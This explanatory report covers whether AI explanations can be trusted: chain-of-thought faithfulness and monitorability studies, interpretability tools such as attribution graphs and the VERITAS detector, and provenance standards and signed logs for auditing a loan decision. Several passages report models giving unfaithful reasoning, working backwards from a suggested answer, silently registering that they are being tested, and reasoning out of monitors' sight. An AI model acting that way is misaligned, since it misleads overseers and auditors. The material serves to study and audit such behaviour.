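METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested the argument. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude and Qwen models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others took work to interpret, such as a line of code that added 4,002 to the length of a phrase.

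In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written steps. METR found only three of these runs in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. The reasoning did not reliably state that the model was using a clue, but it nearly always included the steps for interpreting it. METR's prompt encouraged the models to use the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more often.

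This is good evidence that a model relies on its written reasoning when a task requires it. It is weaker evidence about a loan refusal, because the postcode note is more like a simple hint. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. A mention of the postcode in the reasoning is probably a matter of propensity, which can vary with the model and its training. They also caution that even on a hard task, the text may contain only some of the relevant reasoning.

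### Monitorability

A chain of thought can be useful even when it is incomplete, so some researchers now study what a reader can detect from it. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can predict specified properties of a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought.

An invented example from METR shows how monitorability differs from faithfulness. The clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, later wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The reasoning is unfaithful because it gives a false source for the calculation, but it is monitorable for clue use because a reader can easily tell that the model did not solve the original problem.

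METR measured this by giving OpenAI's o3 model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and correctly identified 96.2% of the runs in which it had not. The detection rate was about 99% even for the simplest clues, which the reasoning often did not acknowledge.

A correct answer to a very hard problem probably looks suspicious when the working is missing. A loan refusal wouldn't, because the missed payments are a plausible reason whether or not the postcode mattered. False alarms would also be a problem. If the postcode decided 10 of 1,000 applications, a monitor with METR's error rates would flag nearly all of those 10, along with about 38 that the postcode didn't decide.

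In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose two simpler measures. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains every step the person would need to reach the same answer. They used a language model to score the reasoning of five models on hard problems those models had solved. All five scored above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage.

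These scores describe the text and do not show that the model depended on it. If a model settled on its answer first and then wrote a sound proof, the proof would still get full marks for coverage. Emmons and colleagues chose hard problems partly because a model is more likely to need its reasoning to solve them.

The bank would have to test monitorability for the postcode directly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one suitable kind of test, in which researchers change the input, check whether the behaviour changes, and see whether a monitor can infer the corresponding change in the reasoning. The bank could run many files with and without the postcode note and give a reader only the reasoning. The score would be how well the reader identified the files in which the note had changed the recommendation.

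## Can looking inside the model check its explanation?

Removing the postcode note and rerunning the request tests only an influence that somebody thought to remove, and it doesn't show how the note affected the answer. Some researchers therefore study the numbers the network calculates between reading the file and answering.

For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Anyone running the model on their own computers can copy these numbers, or change them and let the calculation continue, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

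### Probes and activation patching

The bank could build a probe that detects the postcode note from an activation. It would run 1,000 files through the model, half of them with a note about a high-default area, and save the activations from one layer. It would then fit a weighted sum of the numbers in each activation, so that files with the note get a high total. If the probe also works on new files, that layer contains information about the note.

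This does not show that the model used the information. The note was in the model's input, so the activations will probably contain some trace of it even if the note has no effect on the recommendation. The probes that Boppana and colleagues used to detect early commitment have a similar limit, since they can predict an answer without showing what produced it.

Activation patching, which van Dort and Heuss applied to citations, tests for an effect by copying activations from one run into another. Suppose P(decline) is 0.90 when the note describes a high-default area and 0.40 when it describes a different area. The bank repeats the second run, but at one layer it replaces the activation at the postcode with the one from the first run. If P(decline) rises to 0.80, the patch has restored (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 80% of the difference. That activation is enough to produce most of the postcode's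 effect, although other activations might be enough too, as with the two records of the same debt.

Researchers have used patching to find steps that a model never writes down. *Opening the Black Box* describes studies of questions that require two linked facts. In one study, early layers identified the linking item and later layers used it to find the answer. Many wrong answers occurred because the model identified the linking item too late, and copying a later activation back to an earlier layer could correct them. But models often skip the linking item and associate the question directly with the answer. Even when the answer is the same, an identically worded explanation that goes through both facts could be accurate if the model used the linking item and wrong if it didn't.

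### Attribution graphs

Patching shows where an effect occurs, but not what the activation represents. Single neurons are hard to label because many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to get around this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They traced each answer through an approximate copy of the model, in four steps:

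1. They trained the copy to reproduce what the original's neurons do, using 30 million "features" that often correspond to a recognizable idea, such as Texas.
2. For each prompt, they added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the copy and the original. Nobody can interpret these nodes. The researchers also took the attention weights directly from the original without explaining them.
3. They calculated how strongly the active features affected one another and the output. After removing weak connections and grouping related features by hand, they had a diagram called an attribution graph.
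4. They treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the same features in the original model.

In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". A shortcut to the answer operated alongside this path. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features identified from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This specific, predictable change is strong evidence that the unwritten Texas step affected the answer.

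Some of these tests are less informative than others, because the way the researchers made their changes guaranteed that some internal effects would match the graph. They therefore relied mostly on changes in the model's output.

### Two explanations that did not match the computation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the same research, describes how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One internal path estimates the approximate size of the sum, while another works out its last digit. For example, if the estimate were between 88 and 97, only 95 would end in 5. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the 1.

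The schoolbook method in the model's explanation is valid and gives the same answer, so a reader who checked it would find no error. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding during training. If so, the explanation can differ from the model's actual method without any intent to mislead. A model's stated reasons for refusing a loan could be inaccurate in the same way, since it can learn how loan officers justify refusals without learning to decide as they do.

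In the other case, which involved written reasoning, the researchers gave the model a hard mathematics problem with an incorrect suggested answer and found that it sometimes worked backwards from the suggestion. In an invented example, the task is to find the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 10, and the user suggests 6. A model working backwards would divide 6 by 10, write that the cosine is 0.6, and then multiply by 10 to get 6. The written steps would look like an ordinary calculation, even though the 0.6 came from the suggested answer.

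On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step of calculating the square root of 64. When the model had to compute a hard cosine without a suggested answer, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. Finding no trace is weaker evidence than the backwards path, because the calculation could have happened in a part of the model that the method does not capture.

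### How much the graphs left unexplained

That part is large. Anthropic says that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the total computation, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools. The researchers don't give an overall percentage for the computation captured. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even their graphs cover only a small part of what the model did.

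A person also needed several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. A loan file with five records and a long chain of thought could run to thousands of words, so nobody could have checked every refusal this way in 2025. Even if a graph showed a path from the missed payments to "decline", the postcode could still have influenced the decision through the error nodes.

### Turning internal activity into text

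Newer tools are meant to save this labour by describing activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other estimates the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the estimate is close to the original activation.

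The descriptions became more informative during training. They could include a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it, which is the kind of information a bank would want to look for. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also found cases where the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested, although its text did not mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

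They had good reason to do so, because the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. It does not penalize the pair for a false detail if the activation can still be rebuilt well. The describing model might also add details merely because they tend to go with the rest of the description. If a readout reads "applicant from a poor area, probably risky", the area might be in the activation while the describing model added the risk.

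The Jacobian lens, another tool from Anthropic, does not need a second language model. It estimates how a small change in an activation at one layer usually affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones, by averaging over ordinary text. It then uses the model's own last step to convert the result into a score for each word:

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the activation, J is the average effect, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. W converts the result into scores, which softmax turns into probabilities. If "risky" scores highly, an activation like this usually makes the model more likely to write "risky" now or later. Because J is an average, the effect in a particular response may differ.

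The averaging also adds noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a revised version that averages each group of similar activations separately, mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts, and filters out spurious words. It was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, although they present the work as preliminary.

### A detector for unfaithful reasoning

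Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used the original Jacobian lens to build a detector called VERITAS. It classifies a whole chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful:

1. Software feeds a question and a finished chain of thought into an open-weight model and records its activations at the ends of sentences and clauses. It groups them into five stages, from the first fifth of the reasoning to the last.
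2. The researchers compare faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same questions. At each layer and stage, they use the lens to find the five words most closely associated with the faithful examples.
3. For a new chain of thought, VERITAS measures where these words register in the activations, which of them register most strongly, and how this changes across layers and stages.
4. A simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, turns the measurements into a verdict.

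The labels came from two collections. In BonaFide, every answer followed a misleading hint, and the reasoning counted as faithful if it acknowledged relying on the hint; 87.5% of the examples were unfaithful. For the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench, expert annotators decided which examples were faithful. They agreed closely, but their agreement does not show that they knew how the models had reached their answers.

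The table shows the results with activations from Qwen3-4B. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful examples. A detector that labelled everything unfaithful would be correct on 87.5% of BonaFide but score only 0.5.

| Examples | Number | Language model as judge | Probe at the end of the reasoning | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (hints) | 1,016 | 0.581 | 0.819 | 0.852 |
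| AQuA (algebra) | 354 | 0.673 | 0.730 | 0.765 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 400 | 0.606 | 0.561 | 0.719 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 389 | 0.571 | 0.559 | 0.768 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 161 | 0.444 | 0.517 | 0.641 |
| Average | | 0.575 | 0.637 | 0.749 |

VERITAS averaged 0.737 with activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The best competing method averaged 0.644 with Llama and 0.655 with Qwen3, so VERITAS scored about 0.09 higher with both models.

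The comparison with the judges is less impressive than it looks. The judges were small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, run with reasoning mode off and not trained on the labels. On BonaFide, the label mostly depends on whether the text acknowledges the hint, which a competent reader could check without looking inside any model. The words that best identified faithful reasoning on BonaFide included "text", "provided" and "statement", so VERITAS may partly have been detecting mentions of the supplied material.

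A more basic problem is that the activations VERITAS reads usually come from a different model reading the finished text, not from the model that wrote it. Ten models wrote the reasoning in BonaFide, and four wrote the reasoning in FaithCoT-Bench, including the closed models GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The second model's activations can contain clues that the text is unfaithful, but they don't show how the model that wrote it reached its answer. Wang and colleagues advise treating VERITAS's output as a diagnostic aid and not as a true account of the model's behaviour.

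The detector kept 88% to 90% of its score when the researchers trained it on one part of FaithCoT-Bench and tested it on another. Guessing would have kept about 69%, since it scores 0.5 on any dataset. The error rate would be a serious obstacle for the bank. If 100 of 1,000 explanations were unfaithful and the detector classified 75% of each kind correctly, it would flag 75 unfaithful explanations and 225 faithful ones.

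### Is the readout itself faithful?

A written readout of an activation is also an explanation, and it can be plausible without being faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Probes, feature attribution and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

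Running the tool on a random network is therefore a useful control. If its explanations there are equally convincing, its explanations of the real model are not good evidence. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and report its uncertainty, as they would for a statistical estimate.

Another approach is to make a readout that can be checked by running the model. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write example texts that should produce a given pattern of activity in the model under study. Anyone with access to that model can run it on the text and measure how closely the resulting activity matches. This method matched new activations better than the paired-model method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and it activated 89% of a set of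 features not seen in training. A close match shows that the text produces similar activity, but not that the original activity affected the answer.

Researchers can also test a tool on a model with a hidden behavior they already know about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool to AI agents investigating a model that its developers had trained to misbehave, and these agents did better than agents using other methods. Such tests show that a tool can find something planted, but influences that arise naturally may be harder to find.

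The most direct test of influence is to change the activations that the readout describes, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas. If a readout mentioned a high-default area, the bank could subtract the corresponding pattern from the activations. Suppose P(decline) fell from 0.90 to 0.45, while subtracting random patterns of the same size left it at about 0.89. That would be good evidence that the pattern mattered, but not that the readout describes it correctly. The bank would also have to check that the pattern responds to the area and not, for example, to the word "default". Large changes can push a model into states that never occur in normal use, so a null or surprising result would also need careful interpretation.

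### How researchers judge their progress

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but that a complete account has proven difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic's production monitors rely on tools that do this, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from what it calls "ambitious reverse-engineering", as explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

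The need for such tools is growing because written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its steps weakens as models become able to solve more problems without doing so.

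Some researchers are more hopeful about a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them respond. In one Llama model, a single neuron added the name "John" for two unrelated topics, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

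In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In an image model long considered hard to interpret, ordinary design improvements made at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. If this holds up, researchers may no longer need the approximate copies that left so much in error nodes. But a neuron with a clear label is only one part of a decision. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and a loan refusal could involve many more.

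### Who can use these tools

All of these methods require the model's activations, and most require its weights. A bank that runs an open-weight model has both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for popular open models, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey have released their code and lenses. The bank would still need staff who could run the controls, and it would have to examine the exact version of the model that handled the application.

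A customer of a closed model normally receives only text. The customer's auditor could give that text to an open model, as VERITAS does, but would then be studying the open model's activity. To examine the model that made the recommendation, the auditor would need the provider's cooperation. Providers publish some of their own findings, such as those from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, but these concern a model's general behaviour before release, not why it refused a particular loan.

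## What can provenance standards and signed records guarantee to an auditor?

An auditor who can't examine the model has to work from records made by other people's software. For the refused loan, these might be the bank's retrieval log, a description of where record 3 came from, and the developer's statement of which model it supplied. Provenance standards give such records a common format, and signatures make it possible to detect later changes. But a record can still be wrong even if it follows every standard and has a valid signature.

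### The lending case as a PROV record

The most general standard is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which also publishes many of the web's technical standards. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define its three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea.
- An activity takes place over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities.
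- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or running software.

Because an entity has fixed aspects, a corrected version of record 3 would be a new entity, linked to the old one as a revision. An auditor could then tell which version the assistant received.

PROV connects these types with relations in the past tense, such as "used" and "was derived from", because they describe what has already happened. In PROV's text notation, part of the record for the refused loan might look like this:

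```
entity(ex:record3, [ ex:content="missed payments" ])
entity(ex:record5, [ ex:content="postcode note" ])
entity(ex:recommendation, [ ex:value="decline" ])
activity(ex:run42, 2026-11-02T10:42:00, 2026-11-02T10:42:09)
agent(ex:assistant, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
agent(ex:bank, [ prov:type='prov:Organization' ])

used(ex:run42, ex:record3)
used(ex:run42, ex:record5)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:recommendation, ex:run42)
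wasAssociatedWith(ex:run42, ex:assistant)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:assistant, ex:bank)
```

Run 42 used both records and generated the recommendation. The assistant carried out the run on behalf of the bank, so the bank keeps some responsibility for the result under PROV's definition of delegation.

### Why "used" does not mean "mattered"

The "used" lines for records 3 and 5 have the same form, although in the invented removal test record 5 had a large effect on the recommendation and record 3 had almost none. In PROV, usage is the moment an activity begins to use an entity, and the entity could not have affected the activity before then. So if the applicant's medical file isn't on a complete list of usages, an auditor can rule it out, because the assistant did not read it during the run. A "used" line shows that the assistant read a record, but it does not show that the record affected the recommendation.

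"Was derived from" is meant to be stronger than a chain of use and production, because it also requires the source to have had some effect on the result. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Painting the picture used the paint, but people would not normally say that the picture derives from it. However, PROV does not specify how to establish such an effect. The bank's software could add the line `wasDerivedFrom(ex:recommendation, ex:record3)` merely because the assistant cited record 3, and the line would be valid PROV but would mislead the auditor.

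PROV also has a relation called "was influenced by", which is much broader than changing an output. All the relations in the example imply it, so a search for everything that influenced run 42 would return every record the run used, along with the assistant itself.

A better way to record influence is to run the removal test and add the result, together with the name of whoever ran it. PROV supports this through bundles. A bundle is a named set of provenance statements that is itself an entity, so it can have its own author and date. Moreau and Missier illustrate this with two accounts of the same W3C document, one from the authors' point of view and one following the consortium's publication process. The bank could keep three bundles about the refusal:

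| Bundle | Attributed to | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The retrieval software | Run 42 used records 1 to 5. |
| Citation | The lending assistant | The recommendation derives from record 3. |
| Test | The audit team | Without record 5, P(decline) fell from 0.90 to 0.35. |

An auditor who sees these attributions can give the assistant's statement less weight than the test. If the bank merged all three into one diagram, the lines would look alike.

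*PROV-AGENT* (Souza and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It represents each call to a language model as an activity that uses a prompt and generates a response, so investigators can follow a mistake from one agent's response into the next agent's prompt. However, the link between a prompt and a response does not identify which part of the prompt produced which part of the response.

### What the other standards cover

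PROV lets users decide which facts about a dataset to record. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has selected facts to record for business use. In *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, Bobbit describes eight areas of metadata that the Alliance considered essential, and explains that organisations need to know who is responsible for their data, what has happened to it and how it is being used.

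The standards body OASIS is developing a successor. On the responsible committee's forum, *Data Provenance (DPS) TC* (2026), OASIS announced a public review of a draft dated 7 May 2026. It reported six votes in favour of approving the draft, one more than required. OASIS says the planned framework tracks data's origins, transformations and compliance across databases, tables and pipelines. It also says that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, already has the Alliance's metadata framework in its model cards. With metadata like this, the bank could trace record 3 back to the payment system and check whether it had permission to use the data for lending, but the metadata would not cover what the assistant did with the record.

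Two forthcoming standards cover what an AI system logs while it runs. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, as providing common capabilities, requirements and an information model for use alongside a risk management system. Its European counterpart, EN 18229-1, is meant to support the EU's AI Act, which has its own logging requirements. VDE, a German technology association, lists topics in the European draft, including how to identify events to log, what to record for monitoring after a product is on sale, and special rules for remote biometric identification.

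Both standards were still unfinished in June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, already gives the international standard a 2026 date but still marks the German version as a final draft.

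Both standards connect logging to risk management, which is sensible because no system can log everything. What gets logged therefore depends on which risks somebody foresaw. If the bank never considered that a postcode might affect lending, its system could log the events it had identified as important and still omit the postcode note.

Other standards cover files and software. C2PA, a coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft, developed content credentials, which are signed statements about how an image, video or document was made or edited. Some cameras and image generators attach them automatically. If the applicant sent the bank a photograph of a payslip, the credentials might show which device signed it and whether editing software had changed it, but they would not show whether the salary was correct. Many programs remove credentials when they save a file, so a missing credential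 is weak evidence of tampering.

A bill of materials lists the parts in a piece of software. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI models and datasets. SPDX has a relation called "trainedOn" that links a model to a dataset. The supplier fills in the list. The entry describes the model as a whole, so the same entry would accompany every loan the assistant approved or refused.

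The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a model-signing tool that makes a signed list of fingerprints, one for each of a model's files. A bank can use the list to confirm that the open-weight model on its server is the one the developer released.

| Standard | What it describes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Entities, activities, agents and their relations | W3C Recommendation since April 2013 |
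| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Where a dataset came from and how people may use it | Version 1.0.0, 2024 |
| OASIS Data Provenance Metadata 1.0 | The same ground, as a formal standard | Draft, sent for public review in May 2026 |
| C2PA content credentials | How somebody made and edited a file | In use, first version 2022 |
| SPDX | Parts of a software product | AI and dataset sections added in version 3.0, 2024 |
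| CycloneDX | Parts of a software product | Machine-learning models added in version 1.5, 2023 |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | The exact files of a model and who signed them | Version 1.0, 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging of events in AI systems | Final draft in June 2026 |
| EN 18229-1 | Logging to support the EU's AI Act | At enquiry stage in June 2026 |

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

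Several of these standards rely on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a very common hash function, produces 64 characters. Even a small change to the text gives an unrelated hash. For example, the hash of "abc" begins with ba7816bf, and the hash of "abcd" begins with 88d4266f. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

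A digital signature links a hash to the party that signed it. The bank creates two matching keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Its software signs a hash with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A signed statement by an identified party is called an attestation. The auditor still needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to the bank, usually a certificate from a company that has checked this. If someone steals the private key, their signatures will be indistinguishable from the bank's.

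The bank could protect its log of loan requests in four steps:

1. The logging software writes entry 42, which lists the request, the five records, the time and the recommendation.
2. It hashes the entry together with the hash from the previous entry: h₄₂ = H(h₄₁, entry 42).
3. It signs h₄₂ with the bank's private key.
4. At the end of each day, it sends the latest hash to somebody outside the bank, such as the auditor.

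If an employee later deletes the postcode note from entry 42, h₄₂ changes, and so does every later hash, because each one depends on the hash before it. The bank could recalculate the later hashes and sign them again, but they would no longer match the hash the auditor holds from step 4. Without that step, the altered log would pass every check. The bank could still alter an entry on the day it was written, before sending out the hash.

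Checking a chain like this means going through every entry. A common alternative, the Merkle tree, hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains at the top. To show that one entry belongs to a log of a million, the bank then needs to supply only about 20 other hashes. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to detect fraudulent website certificates. The operator of such a log can still show different versions to different people, so the auditor and the applicant would need to compare the top hashes they received.

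Hashes also make it easier to remove personal data from a log. The bank can delete the text of an old entry but keep its hash, and the rest of the log will still pass the checks. If the text was just a postcode, though, somebody could hash every postcode until one matched. To prevent this, the software adds a long random string to the text before hashing it, and later deletes both.

### What a valid signature leaves open

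If all the checks succeed, the auditor knows that the holder of the bank's key signed this entry and that nobody has changed it since the hash left the bank. The entry may still have any of these faults:

- It may be false. The log will preserve any mistake in the payment data exactly.
- It may be incomplete. Numbered entries reveal that somebody has deleted one, but not that the software never wrote it. An outside count can help with this. If the model's provider billed the bank for 1,000 requests and the log has 990, ten are missing.
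- It may be out of date. The applicant may have shown last month that the missed payments were an error, after the bank had signed its copy of record 3.
- It may be irrelevant. Record 3 can be genuine, correct and present in the context without affecting the recommendation.

A signature on the assistant's citation or chain of thought likewise helps only if somebody later disputes the wording.

An organisation could reasonably reply that signatures were never meant to solve these problems. They do make it harder to alter records after a complaint, and an identified signer can be held responsible for a false statement. But a user who sees a "verified" mark beside a source may wrongly assume that somebody has checked the facts.

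### Audits of training data

Large audits show that provenance records are often wrong when nobody checks them. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets that developers use to train language models. On popular dataset hosting sites, more than 70% had no stated licence, and more than half of the stated licences were wrong. Checking the original creators' terms reduced the share of datasets without a known licence to about 30%. The correct licences were often more restrictive than those stated on the hosting sites.

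A developer could put the wrong label in a bill of materials, sign it and pass it on without anyone lying. Each company along the way would have an authentic record of what the previous one supplied. The researchers found the errors by going back to the sources, and checking signatures would not have revealed them.

The same group's *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined how permissions changed across 14,000 web domains that contribute to common training datasets, using the sites' terms of service and the files that specify which pages automated programs may copy. Within about a year, restrictions had come to cover more than 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. A record of permission from early 2023 could therefore be accurate for data collected then but wrong for the same pages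 collected a year later.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) extended the audit to nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, yet over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial use. The datasets' labels omitted these source restrictions. A lineage record that starts with the dataset would also miss them, so an auditor should check where the record begins as well as whether its links are intact.

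### An outdated record in Minab

The American missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 is a much graver example of an outdated record. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. The building had once been part of a military base, but The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Its watchtowers were gone, and it had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The coding still labelled it a military target when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed its details to Central Command, which runs American operations in the region.

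The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, says that an analyst flagged the change in 2019 in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, relaying CNN's reporting, also says that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes and that the findings never reached the database.

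The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, several years after the fence went up. Old images alone would not explain the mistake, because the military label was even older and nobody had updated it to match the images.

Reports disagree about AI's role in the strike on a school in Iran. A Pentagon investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). The targeting platform was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which had Anthropic's Claude built into it. The Decoder cites earlier reports that the platform suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame human error. Former military leaders told Semafor that a site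 like this would have come from a target list compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have rechecked it in the day or two before the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes the basic problem as an intelligence record that did not adequately reflect a change to the site. Software can work exactly as designed and still pass on such a record. Whether the platform shares the blame depends partly on whether it should have warned users about the record's age, and on how much checking people skipped because a system had suggested the target.

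A signed provenance record could have shown whether Claude ever processed the entry for this building and who last changed that entry. But the false label would have passed every signature and lineage check, because it did come from the agency responsible. Lineage covers only the data a system used, so it would have omitted the analyst's note, which nobody had connected to the target database.

A date can also mislead if it records the wrong event. PROV's generation time is when an entity came into existence, so a database that makes a new copy every night could show yesterday's date beside an observation from 2013. A user needs to see when somebody last checked the fact. PROV allows this as an additional attribute, and it has a relation, "was invalidated by", for marking an entity as expired. In each case, a person or a program must first notice the change and enter it. The Decoder reports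 that targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person for review. This would check whether the record matches current conditions, which a signature can't do.

### Proving which model ran

An auditor who relies on an ordinary signed log must trust the software that writes it. The bank could log the name of an approved model while running a cheaper one, or log a different input from the one the model received. Three stronger techniques reduce the need to trust the bank.

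Secure hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs that hash with a key from the manufacturer. The program can then check the model's files, run the request and sign the hashes of the model, input and output. An auditor compares the model's hash with the one its developer published.

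Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that this protection slowed most typical requests to language models on Nvidia's H100 chips by less than 7%, and that the slowdown was close to zero for the largest models. However, the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors using inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory. Someone with those keys could sign false statements, and the bank or its provider may have the access to the server that such an attack requires.

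A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them, much as a hash does. After answering a request, the provider produces a proof that the committed model calculates this output from this input. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. The obstacle is the time needed to make the proof. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced a proof of less than 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. This was a large advance, but the calculation itself normally takes seconds, and leading models are much larger.

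Under both techniques, the bank can still choose among outputs if the model picks its tokens partly at random. It could run the same application ten times, keep the one refusal and present a valid proof for it. To prevent this, the auditor would have to ensure that the bank could not choose the random numbers, or require proof of every run.

Neither technique identifies which part of the input mattered. A proof for run 42 would cover all five records at once and would be equally valid whether the missed payments, the postcode or a pattern from training had caused the refusal. A proof can, however, make a removal test more trustworthy. The auditor could choose the random numbers and ask for 100 runs with the postcode note and 100 without it, all with proof that the bank used the same model. The difference between the two sets of runs would be the evidence of the note's influence. At 15 minutes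 each, the proofs would take 50 hours on one machine, whereas secure hardware would add little to the time of the runs.

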